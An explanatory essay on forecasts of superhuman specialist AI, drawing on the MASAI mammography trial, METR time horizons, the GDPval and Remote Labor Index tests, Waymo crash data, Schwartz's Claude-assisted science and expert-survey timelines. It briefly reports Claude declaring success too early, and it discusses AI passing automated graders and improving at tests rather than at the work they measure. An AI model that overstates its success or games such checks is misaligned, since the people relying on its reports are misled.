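AI-supported breast screening has been through the next stage, a randomized trial. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either that procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

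Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. More detections help only if they include cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

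The trial set out to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, with a margin of 20%. The ratio of the two rates is

1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI group passed, though not by much. The interval also includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference at all. AusDoc's headline says that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, which is more than the trial established. In absolute numbers the gap comes to about 11 women out of 53,000.

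Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did improve significantly. With D cancers detected at screening and I interval cancers, it is

sensitivity = D / (D + I)

This gives a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% for the AI group and about 74% for the other group. The radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the larger D. Some small cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding more of them would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

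MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a score on past images, because it shows what happened to women whose mammograms went through the new procedure. It supports using the program alongside a radiologist. Since a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, it can't show how the program would do alone or against the best readers. The trial also took almost five years, from the first enrollment in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026, and developers could have changed such programs in that time.

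Few products go through a trial like this. An analysis cited by Stanford HAI covered the 1,016 AI medical devices that the American regulator, the FDA, had authorised by the end of 2024. Among the devices with any clinical studies, 2.4% had data from randomised trials. Most reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. Better evidence is becoming more common, however. The number of papers reporting prospective trials of AI for medical images, which follow new patients instead of using old records, rose from 417 in 2024 to 536 in 2025.

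### Radiologists after ten years of forecasts

Radiology has used deep learning routinely for longer than any other medical field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

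By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, 1,039 of them for radiology. Demand for radiologists rose over the same years. Deena Mousa's 2025 essay in Works in Progress reports that American diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

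His correction is reasonable, and it separates two claims that the forecast had combined. The first is that software would read certain images as well as radiologists do, and MASAI and similar trials support a version of this for some kinds of image. The second is that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists, which doesn't follow from the first. A typical product looks for one condition on one kind of scan, while a radiologist looks for everything. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

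Even perfect software that took over all the interpretation would cut each radiologist's work by only 36%, so a hospital could get by with 64 radiologists for every 100 it had before. If cheaper and faster reading led doctors to order 60% more scans, and the remaining work grew in proportion, the hospital would need about 102. Demand for reading is growing for other reasons too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German screening, reports that programmes already lack radiologists and that new guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

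Routine use can also change how well people work without the software. In a colonoscopy trial, software that points out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But Sánchez describes another study in which doctors who had become used to such software found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28.4% before its introduction. The second study only compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on the software has to plan for how doctors will work when it fails.

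The AI tools that spread fastest in hospitals in 2025 listen to consultations and write the notes, rather than diagnose patients. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of hospitals using Epic's record system had adopted them. Errors are easy to catch because the doctor remembers what the patient said and can check a note in a minute.

### What a small error rate does to a long task

Much professional work takes many more steps than a single diagnosis, and small error rates compound over those steps, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability P = pⁿ. The table compares a system that gets one step in 50 wrong with a system that gets one in 500 wrong.

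| Steps in the task | p = 98% | p = 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

On a test with single-step questions, the two would look almost equally good. On a job with 200 steps, one is useless and the other succeeds two times out of three. The formula also gives the longest task that a system can finish with a chosen reliability:

n = ln P / ln p

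The weaker system has a 50% chance of finishing a 34-step task, and the stronger one has the same chance of finishing a 346-step task. For an 80% chance, the tasks can be only 11 and 111 steps long. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes tasks about ten times as long feasible, but requiring higher reliability shortens them.

Checking helps as much as accuracy. If a system or its user catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the success rate per step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 98% and c at 90%, the rate becomes 99.8%, so good checking makes the weaker system as reliable as the stronger one. This is another reason why programming, with its test suites, has advanced faster than fields where nobody notices mistakes until much later.

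METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to n in hours instead of steps. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, records which of them a model completes, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it falls to 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

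If a model made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. The real gap can be much wider. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, or 9% as long. Accumulating errors can't fully explain this gap. Tasks of the same length also differ in how well they suit the model, so it fails at some short ones and completes some long ones. The 80% horizon is more useful to a customer than the 50% horizon, but even an 80% success rate would be poor for an accountant.

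METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows the 50% horizon rising from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figures for 2026 are much harder to interpret. METR puts the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon depends on finding the task lengths at which a model begins to fail, and a strong model fails too few of the available tasks to locate that point. If a suite had only five tasks that take a person longer than 16 hours, one lucky or unlucky attempt would change a model's score on them by 20 percentage points.

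The values also depend on the fitting method, and a correction in March 2026 cut those of recent models by up to 20%. None of this suggests that progress has stopped, since "at least 16 hours" is more than four times GPT-5's figure. But the 2026 values can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed. They also describe tasks that a program can usually score, so they provide little direct evidence about a lawyer's or a doctor's weekly work.

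### Tests made from paid work

Stanford HAI reports that AI models scored between 60% and 90% in tests of tax work, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Such scores would be respectable in an exam, but they would be worrying in professional work such as preparing taxes. Two tests from 2025 came closer to real jobs by using tasks that people are paid to do, and they produced very different results.

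OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. OpenAI chose occupations with high total wages and left out those with mainly physical work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human original without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, tied or won in just under 48% of comparisons. Three months later, GPT-5.2 reached the 71% already mentioned.

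The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers did for clients, including product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average and charged about $630. Each AI agent received the client's brief and accompanying files. Evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at publication, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

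| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Typical result | documents, slides, spreadsheets | animations, 3D models, plans, games |
| Judges | professionals in the same occupation | evaluators taking the client's side |
| Best score at publication | 48% | 2.5% |

Length alone could account for a large part of the gap. A 29-hour project is about four times as long as a GDPval task. If all four quarters of a project had to be good enough, and an agent had a 48% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete about 5% of projects (0.48⁴). This calculation is crude, because success on a GDPval task means matching another person's work, and part of a project might not have to meet that standard.

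The two tests also set different kinds of task. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which suits a language model. To make an animation, an agent must operate specialised software, look at the result and notice if an object changes shape between scenes. Many of the rejected projects had unusable files or missing parts, so the agents often failed before quality mattered. Part of a professional's skill also lies in finding out what a client wants, but GDPval's tasks spell this out, and neither test lets the worker ask questions.

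The scores are from 2025 models, and agents have improved considerably since. The difference arises because a system can match a professional on most parts of a job and still be unable to take over the job, and that should hold for longer than the scores.

### A specialist on the road

In driving, a specialist system now works without a person to catch its mistakes. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, more than 11 years after the project began, and then expanded city by city. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel.

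Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Developers of medical software rarely have anything like this much evidence from unsupervised use.

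Critics have raised several problems with the comparison. Waymo's staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check the crash counts because the company has to report its crashes to the federal government. People often don't report minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, so the researchers had to estimate a correction. The human figures come from the same areas and exclude motorways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers, but they can't account for every difference in weather, time of day or type of trip.

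Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion about whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. If a fleet drives m miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/m fatal crashes per mile. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need 275 million such miles to show that it was no worse than American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had between one and two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles, so a count of zero, one or two would be weak evidence either way.

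Whether a driving system counts as superhuman depends most on which drivers it is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a system can beat it without driving better than a careful person. In 2022, Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the car that had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for a model of an ideal human driver who is always sober and attentive. This suggests that the software performed better than a very good driver would, but the result comes from the developer and is based on a small number of simulated cases.

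A service with a low crash rate can also be unreliable. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company suspended its service. Cars that run the same software can fail across a whole city at the same moment, which is far more disruptive than one confused driver. Crash rates averaged over millions of ordinary miles don't measure that risk.

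### Choosing problems that suit the model

Waymo spent years adapting a system to a fixed task, whereas Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, has tried looking for tasks that fit existing systems. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on the website of Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes what happened when he stopped treating Claude as a human collaborator.

He started from an earlier experiment, *Vibe physics*, in which he had supervised Claude as one would a graduate student and produced a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge whether the work was right. He came to think the difficulty was partly a poor match between the model and the work. Most of science is unlike mathematics, where one can state a problem completely and check the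 answer beyond doubt.

The problems he calls "Claude-shaped" draw on broad knowledge, programming, mathematics and very fast reading of papers and data. His main example is BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. NDTV Profit reports that it computed 30 complex integrals from particle physics, 15 of them for the first time. The same kinds of equation appear in distant fields, so Claude could apply the methods there. In three months this led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, including a study of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations, a model of the lives of forest trees and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

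The central part of each of these tasks can be checked, as one would expect from the record of reinforcement learning. Claude could not supply a good reason to do a particular calculation, and its results were often correct but of little interest. An ecologist told Schwartz that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also found that Claude declares success too early, misjudges how long a task will take, and works through long calculations by brute force when it could build a faster tool. He advises scientists to look at the plots themselves, question the conclusions and decide what is worth pursuing.

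For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to researchers who had tried Anthropic's toolkit for laboratories. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours, said its suggestions for the next analysis very often included his own top three and a couple he hadn't thought of. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute found its literature reviews fast and well documented, but his team had to check them carefully for mistakes, and he thought people were better at connecting distant ideas.

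Schwartz's numbers measure output, and a manuscript is not yet an accepted result. He published them on the developer's own site, though he was frank about the failures. He admits that he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends to agree with them in unfamiliar fields. Most of the 18 fields are not his own, so the reliability of that work depends on specialists having time to check it. At 36 manuscripts in three months, they would receive a new one every two and a half days on average.

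## What readiness implies for timelines

If the methods for building specialist systems are mature, superhuman specialists in most fields might be only a few years away. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The components of a specialist system already exist: training methods, general models to start from, and tools.
2. A specialist for a new field therefore needs only data from that field and known engineering.
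3. Companies can gather the data and do the engineering for most fields within a few years.
4. So most fields will have a superhuman specialist within a few years.

Kai-Fu Lee argues that AI has moved from discovery to implementation, which amounts to claiming that only data and engineering are missing. Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Tom Reed doubt that anyone can gather the data quickly. Forethought expects much faster progress than they do, but agrees that today's methods would need too much data. It expects AI systems to invent a better learning method first, so its forecast depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety limits the pace wherever mistakes are dangerous.

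However these disputes are resolved, the argument also has a gap, because a field's data mostly record the work of ordinary practitioners. A system could learn everything in the data and still perform worse than the best practitioners.

### Ng's one-second rule

In 2016 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business executives a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included finding abusive posts and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He was referring to supervised learning, which he warned needed a lot of data, such as tens of thousands of hours of audio for speech recognition.

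Ng's one-second rule worked well for speech and photographs, but a one-second task can still be hard to do reliably. A car that checks once a second whether it is about to hit someone, and is right 99.99% of the time, will make a mistake about every 2.8 hours. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public almost four years after Ng's article.

Language models now complete programming tasks that take people hours, so the time a person needs to think has become a poor guide to what AI can do. Readers could easily take Ng's rule as a limit, though he didn't claim that longer tasks were out of reach.

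Ng also thought that data would protect a company from competitors, because a good team could copy most software within a year or two but couldn't get someone else's data. For language models, data has been a weaker barrier, because rivals can train on a leading model's answers, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out. That makes it cheaper for a second company to enter a field, but the first company still has to find the data.

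### The milestones of 2016

In mid-2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Of those invited, 352 (21%) responded, and a random subset of at least 24 considered each milestone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the number of years until the combined forecast probability of each milestone reached 50%.

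Levermore (2023) judged which of the milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. Comparing his verdicts with the dates in the original paper gives this count:

- Eight came early. AI could sort unfamiliar objects into categories, show a filmed scene from a new angle, transcribe speech, write simple Python programs, answer three kinds of factual question and explain its moves in games.
- Two had come by the time their dates had passed: winning at poker and learning to sort long lists.
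- Four were late: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning half of a set of Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry.
- The other 18 had not come and were not yet due.

The number of milestones counted as early or late depends on the wording of the survey question. The survey asked it in two ways, and Levermore used only the answers to the one that gave earlier dates for several milestones. By those dates, six came early, four on time and five late. He also changed his mind about StarCraft in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of his post.

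If ease of scoring explained the pattern, games should have come first. The table groups the milestones by kind.

| Kind of milestone | Number | Reached by February 2023 | Can a program score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, explanations, simple code | 5 | 5 | code yes, the rest mostly no |
| Images and video | 3 | 2 | mostly |
| Translation and speech | 6 | 1 | partly |
| Mathematics, sorting, physical laws | 4 | 1 | mostly |
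| Games | 7 | 1 | yes |
| Essays, songs, fiction | 4 | 0 | no |
| Robots | 3 | 0 | partly |

Several of the game milestones limited how much the system could practise. One required beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played, and another allowed less than ten minutes with an unfamiliar computer game. These milestones test sample efficiency, a weakness of neural networks even when the score is exact. For Angry Birds, the explanation may be that large laboratories had little reason to try. Levermore could count only public results, while the survey had asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to.

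Data coverage fits the results up to 2023 better than ease of scoring does. The web contained vast numbers of answers, explanations and programs, but almost no recordings of robot movements. *A Stargate for Data* likewise observes that current systems tend to do worst where the data are private, expensive or not digital.

Ease of scoring became important later, in mathematics. The surveyed researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition after about 34 years, in 2050. Two systems have since proved all 12 problems from the 2025 competition, roughly 24 years early, though under different conditions from the human entrants. The researchers expected AI to produce publishable mathematical research around 2059. AI systems have already proved some publishable theorems, but the milestone requires them to do this routinely and to choose the theorems themselves, so it is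 at most partly met. Proof checkers had existed for decades, but they became much more useful once language models were good enough at mathematics to guess a correct step fairly often.

The 2016 forecasts were somewhat informative. Levermore gives them a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Shuffling the dates among the milestones raised the score to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first. But the forecasts gave only eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of arriving by his cut-off, so this is a small test. A 2022 survey seems to have done worse. A reader of Levermore's post complained that its experts put several milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months.

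The respondents also expected AI to replace surgeons long before it replaced AI researchers. Their estimates varied with the region where they had studied, from 31 to 46 years for surgeons and from 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. In the fastest forecasts of 2026, AI research is automated before surgery.

### Does each field need its own practice data?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most fields offer them nothing to practise on. Outside programming, most writing about a job doesn't record the steps of the work, and Reed compares training on it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Reed thinks a more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still have no relevant data.

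Reed also doubts that AI could create the missing practice through simulation. A system that designs restaurants can't measure whether its designs are improving unless customers eat there, because their preferences become known only when they choose and pay. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard coding test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself only against tests might get better at the tests without getting better at the work they are meant to measure.

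Reed therefore expects most superhuman abilities to come from using AI in the economy and learning from the results. AI companies might enter industries themselves, one after another. The argument for learning from use is strongest for work that depends on how people react, such as sales or diplomacy.

It is weaker as a forecast of speed. Reed cites the company Mechanize, where one engineer spends a week building a practice environment to fix a single observed failure. The work is laborious, but many engineers can do it at once. If a profession needed 5,000 such environments, 100 engineers could build them in about a year. Covering 100 professions in that year would take 10,000 engineers and cost $3 billion at $300,000 each. AI companies' data budgets are already on that scale, so the shortage of experts could be harder to overcome than the cost.

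Patel is more optimistic than Reed about common tasks. He thinks companies can quite easily train models to do the work that accountants or analysts often do. He is more doubtful about jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, and includes software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

In an earlier exchange, the disagreement about dates depended on whether AI would speed up its own research. According to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as well as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a similar date for the first but expected the second by the end of 2028. He thought AI would start speeding up research once it could do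 the coding, so a method that might otherwise come in 2032 would arrive within months.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought divides progress into three phases. In the first, current methods keep improving until an AI company would make as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. In the second, AI research accelerates inside data centres, and the systems develop a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. In the third, AI uses that method to learn thousands of jobs from real data. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the acceleration.

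The reply to Reed is that learning methods carry over to new fields even though trained networks don't. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, but trained a separate network for each. Similarly, a physicist can't treat patients but could have learned medicine with the same brain.

These examples show less than Forethought's argument requires. AlphaZero's method worked across games with exact rules and unlimited practice, but it still needed a huge number of practice games to learn each one. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also work for images, sound and robot control, but they usually need large datasets there too. The argument depends on a method whose efficiency carries over from digital tasks to hospitals and building sites. Human learning shows that such a method is possible, but nobody knows how to program it.

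Forethought suggests developing candidate methods on mathematics and code, then testing them on very different tasks, such as specialised accounting software and government IT systems. Success on those tasks would be good evidence that a method works for office jobs in general. Reed objects that researchers can't choose well between learning methods without realistic, varied problems to test them on.

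The estimate that 1,000 workers could record 300 years of experience in four months is correct as arithmetic. The total is 333 years, which equals five years of professional training for each of 67 people. That should be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person. It would also cover uncommon events fairly well, since something that happens to each worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times in the recordings.

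Recording 1,000 people at once doesn't make their work finish sooner. If lawsuits in a field take two years from filing to judgment, recording 1,000 lawyers for four months would capture at most a sixth of any case. Cancer treatment and long-term investment have the same problem. The recordings would show what practitioners do, but often not whether it worked. Old files could supply many of the outcomes, but usually not the steps that led to them.

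Recordings of average practitioners also wouldn't be enough for a superhuman specialist. Forethought discusses a similar limit in AI research. So far, developers have improved their data largely by collecting what human experts already know, and beyond that level AI has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That argument is good for mathematics and programming, but in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as law, recorded work might produce a competent system much sooner than a superhuman one.

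The whole forecast also depends on automated AI research coming first, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay it. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run next. Reed told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that take real experience to learn, including running huge computing clusters. The time until specialists arrive is roughly

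T = a + b + c

where a is the time until AI can replace a company's researchers, b is the time it then takes to find an efficient learning method, and c is the time to learn the jobs. If b and c are one year each and a is two years, specialists arrive in four years. If a is ten years, they arrive in 12. The four months of recording make little difference to the result.

Forethought identifies another delay during the acceleration. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no such material would exist for a technique that AI had just invented. Forethought would still be surprised if data problems more than doubled the acceleration's length.

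Evidence on whether automated AI research is near is mixed. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers most often named coding ability as a sign that it was. Several mentioned METR's time horizons, and one asked when models would reach a horizon of 40 hours. The best models have already reached 16 hours or more. But coding is only part of the job, and time horizons are weak evidence of whether a model can choose worthwhile research questions.

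### Safety, institutions and competition

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as a case study. As Transformer summarises it, developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical considerations limited how quickly they could learn from each round. A car company has to keep failures rare from the beginning because they can hurt people, unlike the millions of games AlphaZero could lose.

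Money can shorten some of these delays. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 5.5 years to drive the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for a safety comparison. A fleet of 10,000 would need less than seven months, but a regulator would have to allow that many unproven cars onto the road. More money doesn't help when the outcome is slow to appear. If doctors need two years to see whether a treatment worked, and developers need five successive rounds of improvement, the process takes ten years regardless of the number of patients.

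Forethought replies that competition would force reluctant firms to follow the first adopter. This argument is most persuasive where customers can judge quality quickly and errors do little harm. In surgery, a hospital that waits for trial results before adopting a system may lose little business to one that doesn't.

However, institutions can adopt software quickly, even in a high-stakes field, when it fits into a product they already use, as happened with Epic's sepsis model. Gathering good evidence that the software works still takes years, so the public could hear claims of superhuman performance long before superhuman specialist systems exist.

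In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. He points out that personal computers were useful in most jobs about 20 years before they were used in most. Slow adoption would also delay capability if Reed is right that systems have to learn through use, but it would mainly delay the benefits if Forethought is right.

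### Dates for general AI and dates for one field

Most published forecasts concern general AI, and their definitions differ widely. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?", 2026) compares three of them. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, an AI that can replace people in an AI laboratory's coding work. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, uses a definition based on professional performance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents LEAP's answers from April and May.

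Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results of the survey that began in 2016 and that AI Impacts has continued. The table also includes these results, along with figures from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | automated coder | 2028 |
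| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
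| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | machines could do every occupation | 2098 |

The AI Impacts dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans and for machines doing every occupation are 56 years apart, down from 77 years in 2016. Yet a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, so a single date from one deserves little trust.

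The direction of change in the forecasts is more informative than the dates themselves. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that do every task better than humans moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. That round had 1,580 usable responses, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

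Recent forecasts of short-term progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of predictions and finds that skilled general forecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Participants in a 2025 survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Accuracy over a year or two is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it doesn't test predictions about work that has no benchmark.

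Even an accurate date for general AI would not tell us when to expect a specialist in one field, because general AI has to cover nearly every field, including the slowest. Superhuman chess programs, for example, arrived decades before any date in the table. Suppose each of 20 fields has an independent 90% chance of having a superhuman specialist by 2035. The chance that all 20 have one is then only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A forecaster could therefore expect a specialist in almost any given field by 2035 and still expect general AI much later.

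A system that meets LEAP's definition could also arrive before superhuman specialists do, because the definition requires only the level of the top tenth of professionals, which is well below the best in a field. Such a system could still diagnose less accurately than the best surgeons or argue less well than the best barristers. The definition also excludes physical work, so a forecast based on it does not give a date for a robot surgeon.

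The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) forecasts improvement in many specialised fields by 2028–2030, but finds that experts disagree about how much and how soon. The disagreement between Forethought and Reed bears on how far apart the dates for superhuman systems in different fields would be. If one efficient learning method could master most jobs, most fields would get such systems soon after its discovery, and a forecast for general AI would be a reasonable guide to each. If each field had to build up its own practice data, as in a world of Drexler's separate services, programming could be decades ahead of surgery.
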